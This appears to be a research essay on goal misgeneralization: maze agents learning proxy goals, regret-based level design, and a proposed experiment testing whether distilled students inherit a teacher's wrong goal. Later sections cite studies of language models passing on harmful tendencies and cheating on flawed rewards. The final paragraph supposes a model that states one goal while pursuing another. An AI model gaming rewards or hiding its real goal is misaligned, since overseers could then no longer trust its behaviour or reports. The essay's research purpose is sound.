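An adversary that looked only for low scores would pick mazes where walls seal off the cheese and no policy can do better. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such an adversary, about 80% of the levels it kept under most training mixes were unsolvable, and the mice failed to learn even the ordinary mazes. An adversary that seeks high regret ignores unsolvable mazes because their regret is zero.

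The guarantee is weaker if the policy can't see the whole level, because some regret is then unavoidable. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem, where learning stagnates once the agent has reached the regret bound in all levels, because the adversary then offers only levels where the agent can't improve further.

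Practical versions approximate the adversary with a store of 4,096 levels. Prioritized level replay samples new levels, estimates the mouse's regret in each, keeps the levels with the highest regret, and trains on them. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the stored levels, such as adding a wall, so that one useful level can produce many similar ones. To estimate regret, the program subtracts the mouse's current average score in a level from the highest score it has had there. An idealised version replaces that highest score with the best possible score, computed exactly from the layout.

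### How many levels it took

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained mice with $\alpha$ set to 0, 1, and values from 0.00001 to 0.1, then scored them on 256 distinguishing levels. The thresholds below are approximate. The CoinRun row comes from Langosco and colleagues, who tested no positive share below 2%.

| Environment | Share of distinguishing levels at which standard training avoided the proxy | Regret-based training |
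|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | All versions succeeded at 1%, some at less |
| Cheese on a Dish | About 1% | Succeeded at smaller shares than standard training |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | Succeeded with exact regret; ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than standard training |
| CoinRun | 2% was enough for a large improvement | Not tried |

ACCEL with exact regret was the most reliable combination, and avoided learning the proxy goal in all three gridworlds at every positive $\alpha$ tested. With $\alpha=0$ it had nothing to amplify, and succeeded only when its edits could move the cheese out of the corner. ACCEL with estimated regret failed in Keys and Chests because the mouse rarely gets a high score by luck when chests are scarce. Its best score so far then underestimates what is possible, so the level appears to have little regret.

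The measured thresholds for standard training are surprisingly high. Training ran for 200 million steps in the cheese mazes, in cycles of 128 steps on 256 parallel copies of the game. If each cycle drew a new maze for every copy, a mouse saw about 1.6 million mazes. At $\alpha=0.01$, about 16,000 of those would have had the cheese away from the corner, yet mice in Cheese in the Corner still learned to ignore the cheese.

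Part of the explanation may be that a mouse that consistently heads for the corner learns little from such a maze. It gets no reward there and no indication of which moves would have earned more. A single step towards the cheese doesn't help if the mouse then turns back. Only a run that happens to end at the cheese gives it a useful signal. This would also fit the lower threshold in CoinRun, where an agent running right often hits a misplaced coin by accident.

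More training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish with $\alpha=0.001$, standard training gradually stopped producing the proxy after 200 million steps. At lower values of $\alpha$, standard training did not reach in 1,500 million steps the level that most regret-based methods reached within 200 million.

The learned goal is not always one or the other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested individual mice in 122 copies of one maze that differed only in the cheese's position. With a larger $\alpha$ or a better method, the mouse reached the cheese in more positions, but some mice had blind spots, positions where they reliably missed it, which a single average over test levels would not reveal.

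Even a high share of distinguishing levels can rule out one proxy and leave another. This may be why the mice of Langosco and colleagues kept relying on location when the cheese could lie anywhere in a region around the top-right corner. In a 5 by 5 region, 24 of the 25 squares are outside the corner, so nearly every maze penalises a mouse that sits in the corner, but none penalises a mouse that first heads for the top right and then looks for cheese nearby. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried something similar, restricting only their distinguishing levels to such a region, and standard training did poorly whatever the region's size. The value of $\alpha$ is always relative to one named proxy, for demonstrations as well as rewards.

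### Opposite pulls

In levels that distinguish the two goals, the reward favours the cheese whoever the teacher was, but a corner-seeking teacher's labels favour the corner. The table quantifies this conflict for the 7-by-7 grid. It assumes that getting the cheese earns an undiscounted reward of 1, that the corner-seeking student never crosses the cheese by accident, and that a cheese-seeking teacher's recordings would also contain 120 moves that distinguish the goals.

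| Training signal | Cheese-seeking student | Corner-seeking student |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward (higher is better) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Loss against a corner-seeking teacher (lower is better) | 0.092 | 0.051 |
| Loss against a cheese-seeking teacher (lower is better) | 0.051 | 0.092 |

If all 1,000 levels had the cheese in the corner, the two students would tie in every row. Levels with the cheese elsewhere distinguish the two goals, so the effect of adding them depends on the source of the training signal. They help a reward-trained mouse, or a student of a cheese-seeker, learn to seek the cheese, but they teach a student of a corner-seeker the wrong goal.

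What if the student trains on both signals at once? Suppose training maximises the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cloning loss, summed over each level. In a distinguishing level, the cheese-seeking student gains 1 in reward and loses $6\times4.04$, or about 24 nats, in imitation. The two balance at

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{24.3}\approx 0.041$$

Above this weight the combined objective favours the corner. The share of distinguishing levels cancels out, because it multiplies both terms. Adding more such levels would make the student's choice matter more, but would not change which goal the objective favours.

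Work on language models gives reasons to expect such conflicts in practice. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) shows that a small step towards the teacher can lower the student's reward even when the teacher scores higher overall. The effect depends on how good the teacher's moves are if the student carries on in its own way afterwards. Adding a reward term to the imitation loss is not enough to resolve the conflict.

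*Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives an example with two routes. The teacher takes the first route 80% of the time and succeeds 94% of the time overall. The student takes the first route 20% of the time. It succeeds on 10% of those attempts and on 80% of its attempts by the other route, or 66% overall. If the student copies the teacher's choice of route but not its skill, its success rate drops to 24%. This student fails more often because it lacks skill on the first route, whereas a student of the corner-seeker would be skilled but go to the wrong place.

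The two signals can be very unequal for a single move in the maze. A cheese-seeking student that takes one step away from the cheese and then resumes its search arrives two steps late, which lowers its return by about 0.2% with a discount factor of 0.999. The corner-seeking teacher's label for the same move adds 4 nats to the imitation loss. Rescaling the rewards would change the ratio, but reward alone does little to discourage the first few steps towards the teacher's behaviour.

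One remedy is to reduce the imitation term over time. *I-SDPO* (2026) models a student that trains on both rewards and a teacher's labels, and predicts a lasting bias whenever the mismatch with the teacher and the weight on imitation both persist. Fading out the labels would end their influence on further training, but it might not remove a goal the student had already learned. Brown and Young found that goals from an early stage of training can survive a later stage with a different reward.

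Some experiments have directly measured how bad labels affect students. Czarnecki and colleagues built a corridor with a reward of 1 at the right end and a penalty of 1 at the left, and used a teacher that always went left. Every method that cloned the teacher's policy failed. In random gridworlds, they also flipped the teacher's preferred move in a quarter of the states. Students that fully copied this altered teacher levelled off at around 2 to 4 points. Adding the true reward raised their score to about 6.5. Students scored about 7, as high as the original teacher, when they imitated the altered teacher only in states where it could expect a higher return than they could.

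That last method suggests a safeguard, but it needs accurate estimates of return under the intended reward. A critic trained only on mazes with the cheese in the corner might assign high value to the corner in every maze, as the CoinRun critic did to the end wall. If so, it would accept the labels it should reject.

Students can also learn the behaviour their labels favour without becoming more like the teacher in other ways. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), one teacher happened to assign higher probabilities to the student's overlong, repetitive answers. The student learned to give such answers but not to reason like the teacher. With a teacher whose preferences matched correctness, the same procedure raised the student's accuracy by 16.2 points. None of these experiments used a teacher with a known proxy goal, so they support the direction of the pull in the mazes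 but not its size.

Keeping only a teacher's successful runs, as the forum proposal for removing goals recommends, would weaken the pull considerably. In distinguishing levels, a corner-seeker succeeds only when the cheese is on its way to the corner. The filter would therefore discard most of the runs in which it walked past the cheese, and with them most of the moves that reveal which goal it has. The remaining runs would fit the goal of reaching the cheese at least as well as the goal of reaching the corner, so the student's goal would again depend mainly on its inductive bias and starting weights.

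## An experiment that would tell the three outcomes apart

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have distilled a teacher with a verified proxy goal and compared its students with students trained on reward. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) assumes that distillation transfers the teacher's behaviour, including any errors that reinforcement learning introduced. That may be right, but its experiments measure skill at competition mathematics, so they don't test this assumption.

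### The nearest evidence

The closest test so far uses language models. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained each teacher on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, and the teacher then gave harmful answers on other subjects too. Each student started as a copy of the original, mostly harmless model and learned from the teacher on ordinary prompts. When students trained on the teacher's written answers to these prompts, a filter first removed the harmful ones.

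The table shows how often students of Llama 3.1-8B teachers gave harmful but coherent answers. The rate was 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers.

| What the student learned from | Broad everyday prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The teacher's scores for the student's own answers (on-policy distillation) | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| The teacher's full probabilities (soft labels) | 71.5% | 31.8% |

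The mathematics problems passed on much less, although there were about six times as many of them. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities on correct solutions the teacher had not written still gave harmful answers 21.8% of the time.

Askin and colleagues also separated the model that wrote the training text from the teacher, the model that labelled it. They used two misaligned versions of Qwen3-14B, one trained on harmful medical tutoring and the other on harmful sports summaries. Students of the tutoring teacher gave harmful answers in about 52% of cases, whichever model had written the text. Students of the summary teacher did so in 13% or 16% of cases, depending on the writer. Changing the teacher therefore shifted the rate by 35 to 40 percentage points, compared with 4 at most for changing the writer.

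This is good evidence that a teacher's labels can pass on a tendency that the training text doesn't display, but weaker evidence about goals. Every student shared its teacher's starting weights, and the training used low-rank adapters, which seem to favour this kind of transfer. The teachers had learned from examples of harmful answers, whereas a misgeneralizing mouse learns from a correct reward. The experiment had no reward-trained students for comparison, and bad advice has no location that an experimenter could move.

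An experiment in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) comes closer to the right design. Students imitated either a safe or an unsafe control policy on identical draws of tasks and states, so any difference between the two groups came from the policy they imitated. The same comparison would work with a proxy-seeking teacher and an intended-goal teacher.

### A proxy that can move

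CoinRun is a poor choice because a habit of running right looks the same as a goal of going right. Cheese on a Dish is better because the dish can be anywhere in the maze, so no fixed sequence of moves leads to it. Touching either the cheese or the dish also ends the level, so every successful run shows clearly which one the agent reached.

In training, the cheese lies on the dish, in a different square each time, but in the test they are apart. Abdel Sadek and colleagues place the two objects independently in their test levels, so one is sometimes walled off or reachable only by way of the other. An experimenter should discard those levels and run each remaining level twice, swapping the cheese and the dish the second time. A mouse that goes to the nearer object or prefers the right-hand side will end up on the same square both times, while a mouse that seeks the dish will follow it to its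 new square.

The coding of the objects needs care, because the network receives six dish grids and only one cheese grid. Write $g_k$ for one of these seven grids, flattened into a list of numbers, $W_k$ for the weights that connect it to the network's first layer, and $\delta$ for the error signal that reaches that layer. For a single training state and a simple, fully connected first layer, the gradient is

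$$\nabla_{W_k}\mathcal{L}=\delta\,g_k^{\top}$$

When the cheese is on the dish, all seven grids are identical, so their weights get identical gradients. This is also true in a convolutional layer. Each training step therefore changes the weights for the cheese grid and for every dish grid by the same amount, whatever the labels are. (Weight decay, which shrinks all weights, is an exception, but it doesn't favour either object.) If the student starts from fresh random weights, training can't single out the cheese. Six of the seven grids mark the dish, so the student will probably go to the dish whichever teacher it had.

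An experimenter who used only these grids could therefore conclude that goals don't pass to students, when the coding had made passing them on nearly impossible. To avoid this, the experimenter should repeat the arms that have no distinguishing levels, using colour pictures like those in Brown and Young's mazes. The cheese and the dish would then differ in colour and shape even when they were together, so labels could in principle affect the two differently. The experimenter would have to check whether pictures produce a dish-seeking teacher as reliably as the six grids do.

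The symmetry also provides a test of the code. If the experimenter blanks five of the six dish grids for some students, the cheese and the dish become interchangeable. Across many students that start from fresh weights and train without distinguishing levels, each object should then come first equally often. A clear imbalance would mean the program has a mistake.

### Two teachers from one start

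The experimenter trains two mice from the same random weights, both with a reward for cheese. One trains only in levels with the cheese on the dish and should become a dish-seeker, while the other trains only in levels with the cheese and dish apart and should become a cheese-seeker. Both should do well in ordinary levels, where the cheese is on the dish, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that even mice trained entirely on separated objects did well there.

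Because both teachers start from the same weights, those weights can't by themselves explain a difference between their students.

The experimenter then tests the teachers and could reasonably keep a pair only if the dish-seeker reaches the dish first in at least 90% of test episodes, the cheese-seeker does the same for the cheese, and both take routes of similar length when the objects are together. The threshold depends on how often a mouse touches the wrong object by accident, which the experimenter can measure by blanking the dish grids and counting how often the cheese-seeker still crosses the dish's square. If this happens in more than a tenth of episodes, no mouse could pass at 90%, and the threshold has to be lowered.

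### What to vary in distillation

Both teachers should label the same set of states. The simplest way to collect these states is to let each teacher play half of the levels, with some random moves to reach less common squares. One student then learns from the dish-seeker's labels and another from the cheese-seeker's. Both students start with the same weights and train on the examples in the same order, so only the labels differ.

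Three settings vary:

- The labels are either single actions or the teacher's probabilities for all four moves.
- The student starts either from fresh random weights or from the weights its teacher had before training.
- Distinguishing levels make up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the total.

This gives 16 combinations. The levels without separated objects are the most important, because a student can't tell from identical demonstrations which teacher made them. A difference between the two groups would have to come from small differences in how the teachers play or from shared weights.

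The smallest positive shares are worth including because a few examples can have a large effect. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), language models trained on about 15,600 distilled examples before reinforcement learning. Only 1.2% of the examples, or roughly 190, showed cheating on the task, but they strongly affected how much most models cheated later. With the number of examples fixed at 2,000, raising the share of cheating examples from 5% to 20% affected both how early cheating began and how common it became. Cheating on a flawed reward is a different failure from pursuing a proxy goal, but these results are a good reason to control the share exactly.

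#### Students trained on reward

The experiment also needs an equal number of students that train without a teacher, on the cheese reward and on levels from the same generator. The dish-seeking teachers trained this way too, but they cannot serve as this group because the experimenter selected them for going to the dish, and the group must include every student the procedure produces.

The reward-trained mice should also match the distilled students in skill. The experimenter can save each reward-trained mouse at several points during training and use the version whose success rate on training levels is closest to the distilled students' rate. Otherwise, a less skilled group might reach the dish less often just because it gets lost more.

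Comparisons between imitation and reinforcement learning can easily mislead when more than the training method differs. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out this problem in many of the language-model studies behind the common view that imitation memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. Those studies also differ in data, optimisation and starting model. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that plain imitation can generalise as well as reinforcement learning, or better, when the training data are suitable. In the maze, a student that imitated 200 levels would be a poor comparison for a mouse that practised on a million.

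#### A short on-policy arm

In a smaller arm, the student plays and its teacher labels the states it reaches, mainly to check whether students fail because they never learned to recover from mistakes. Ten pairs of teachers should be enough. The students would start from the teachers' starting weights and train on soft labels, with no distinguishing levels.

This arm should leave out the reward. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the usual form of on-policy distillation converges to the teacher's policy in all reachable states if the student keeps a separate entry for each state and gives every move a nonzero probability. But when they added a reward, they found a small example in which the student's policy cycled forever. The teacher in that example could distinguish two states that the student could not.

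### Scoring and predictions

As in Brown and Young's tests, each episode has one of three results: the mouse reaches the dish first, reaches the cheese first, or reaches neither before time runs out. The time limit in this experiment is 128 steps.

"Neither" is only a rough measure of incompetence, because a mouse that wanders at random will sometimes bump into an object. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, random agents usually did so before time ran out. The experimenter should therefore score a random walker on the same levels and record how much longer each student's route was than the shortest one.

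The main result is the gap between the students of the two teachers:

$$\Delta=P(\text{dish first}\mid T_{\text{dish}})-P(\text{dish first}\mid T_{\text{cheese}})$$

The table lists what each view predicts, where $T_{\text{dish}}$ is the dish-seeking teacher and $T_{\text{cheese}}$ is the cheese-seeking one. Unless otherwise noted, the results are from levels where the objects are apart.

| Arm | Students inherit the goal | Students copy surface behaviour | Students settle on their own goal |
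|---|---|---|---|
| Any arm, tested on new levels with the cheese on the dish | Students reach it | Many reach neither | Students reach it |
| No distinguishing levels, grids, fresh weights | Little or no gap, because of the coding | Many reach neither | Little or no gap, mostly dish |
| No distinguishing levels, teacher's starting weights | A gap, larger with soft labels | Many reach neither | Little or no gap |
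| No distinguishing levels, pictures, fresh weights, soft labels | A gap, if the labels carry traces of the goal | Many reach neither | Little or no gap |
| 0.1% or 1% distinguishing levels | A large gap early in training | Many reach neither | A gap that grows with the share and with longer training |
| 10% distinguishing levels | A large gap | Many reach neither | A large gap |
| On-policy, no distinguishing levels | A gap like that in the matching arm above | Fewer reach neither | Little or no gap |
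| Reward-trained students, no distinguishing levels | Dish more often than students of the cheese-seeker | Far fewer reach neither than in the distilled groups | Similar to both distilled groups, if reward and imitation produce the same bias |

The 10% row doesn't distinguish a student that inherits its teacher's goal from one that forms its own, because the teachers' moves in that row reveal their goals to any competent student. A large gap there would show only that the distillation had worked.

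### Three invented results

Suppose the students trained without distinguishing levels, from their teachers' starting weights. All the numbers below are invented.

| Invented result | Students of | Dish first | Cheese first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dish-seeker | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| A | Cheese-seeker | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| B | Dish-seeker | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| B | Cheese-seeker | 10% | 86% | 4% |
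| C | Dish-seeker | 24% | 16% | 60% |
| C | Cheese-seeker | 22% | 18% | 60% |

In result A, the teacher made almost no difference, so the likely cause of the 90% is the students' own bias.

Result B is what we would expect if students inherited the teacher's goal. The gap is 80 points, and the cheese-seeker's students went against the bias that six dish grids should give them. If the gap disappeared in students with fresh weights, the goal would probably have been passed on through the initial weights that students share with their teacher.

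Result C suggests surface copying if the students also get lost in new levels with the cheese on the dish. If they do well in those levels, they have learned to navigate, and seeing the two objects apart confused them. Among the episodes that end at an object, the students chose the dish 60% and 55% of the time. That small difference is weak evidence about their goals when most episodes end without reaching either object.

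Comparing the distilled students with the reward-trained students would help a developer choose between the two methods. In result A, if the reward-trained students went to the dish in 89% of episodes, a developer trying to avoid the wrong goal would have no reason to prefer either method. If they did so in 60%, imitation itself would be making the problem worse, whatever the teacher's goal. In result B, if the reward-trained students went to the dish in 89% of episodes, distilling from a cheese-seeker would be a good way to avoid the wrong goal.

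### Counting training runs

Treating every episode as independent would make these results look far more certain than they are. A student that has learned to seek the dish will do so in nearly every level, and mice that differ only in their random seed can have opposite preferences. Ten students tested on 256 levels each provide 2,560 episodes. If half of the episodes end at the dish, the standard error calculated by assuming independence is about 1 percentage point, which is too small.

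For $n$ students with $m$ episodes each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{nm}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

Here $p$ is the share of episodes that end at the dish, and $\rho$ is the correlation between episodes of the same student. If every student always makes the same choice, $\rho$ is 1, and the standard error for ten students rises to 16 percentage points. Even with $\rho=0.5$ it is 11 points, and the 2,560 episodes give only as much information as about 20 independent ones. Adding test levels would hardly reduce the error, so the experimenter has to train more students.

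The same reasoning applies to teachers, because ten students of one dish-seeker are good evidence about that dish-seeker but may be weak evidence about others. Each arm should therefore use many pairs of teachers, with one student per teacher, and the analysis should compare the students within each pair.

The number of pairs needed depends on the result. If each student always makes the same choice, ten pairs would give the gap a standard error of about 13 points in result B, which is small compared with a gap of 80. In result A the standard error would be about 14 points, so a measured gap of 2 would be compatible with a true gap of 25. With 70 pairs, the standard error falls to about 5 points. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used eight seeds for their main comparisons, which would be enough to find strong inheritance but not to rule out a modest amount.

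The experiment would need a manageable amount of compute. Suppose it uses 70 pairs for the two grid arms with soft labels and no distinguishing levels, and ten pairs for each of the other 14 combinations. With 100 reward-trained students and the on-policy arm, that makes about 820 training runs, including the teachers. At 40 minutes each, the runs would take about 550 GPU hours, less than half of the 1,200 that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used for their main experiments. This estimate assumes that distilling a student takes no longer than training a teacher, and excludes the picture version and any teachers that fail their test.

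### From mazes to language models

If students strongly inherited a wrong goal from levels that don't distinguish it from the intended one, that would be worrying for language models distilled from models that learned to reason by reinforcement learning. Checking the demonstrations would not be enough, because a wrong goal could pass through examples in which the teacher did nothing wrong. If students instead settled on their own goals, replacing the teacher with a better one might not help unless the training data included situations that revealed the difference between the goals.

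Pretraining makes either conclusion uncertain. A maze student starts with random weights, whereas a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text and often from safety training. This earlier training affects what it learns later. When Askin and colleagues distilled a harmless teacher into a harmful student, the student became almost as harmless as the original model, but a harmful teacher passed on only part of its behaviour. They suggest that the models' earlier safety training may explain the difference. In *Countdown-Code*, unlike the other models of similar size, Llama 3.1-8B almost never cheated even after training on examples of cheating.

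A second obstacle is that developers often distill a reasoning model into a copy of the pretrained model it started from. Maze students that share their teachers' starting weights only partly reproduce this, because those weights are random and contain no representation of cheese, dishes or anything else. A pretrained model already represents many possible goals, and a little training may be enough to make it favour one. So if mice that started from random weights didn't inherit the wrong goal, that would be only weak evidence that language models wouldn't. A better test would first train one mouse to reach many different objects, then use that mouse as the starting point for both teacher and student.

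The answer may also differ between traits. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) notes that different behaviours and capabilities may transfer at different rates, depending on the data, the student and the training settings. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares distilled reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones. On benign prompts, the rate of stereotyped answers rose from 4.9% to 10.5%, while toxicity rose only from 17.7% to 20.3%. This comparison can't show how much of either increase came from the teacher, but an experiment with a second teacher would.

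Written reasoning is the hardest difference to reproduce in a maze. A mouse reveals its goal only through its moves, whereas a language model may write down what it is trying to do. If a teacher's reasoning contained the words "go to the dish", the student would have evidence of the goal even in a level where the moves gave none. An experimenter could imitate this in the maze by adding the name of each teacher's target to its labels, then test whether students that learn to name the dish also go to it. The written goal might also be wrong or incomplete, so the student could learn to state one goal and pursue another.
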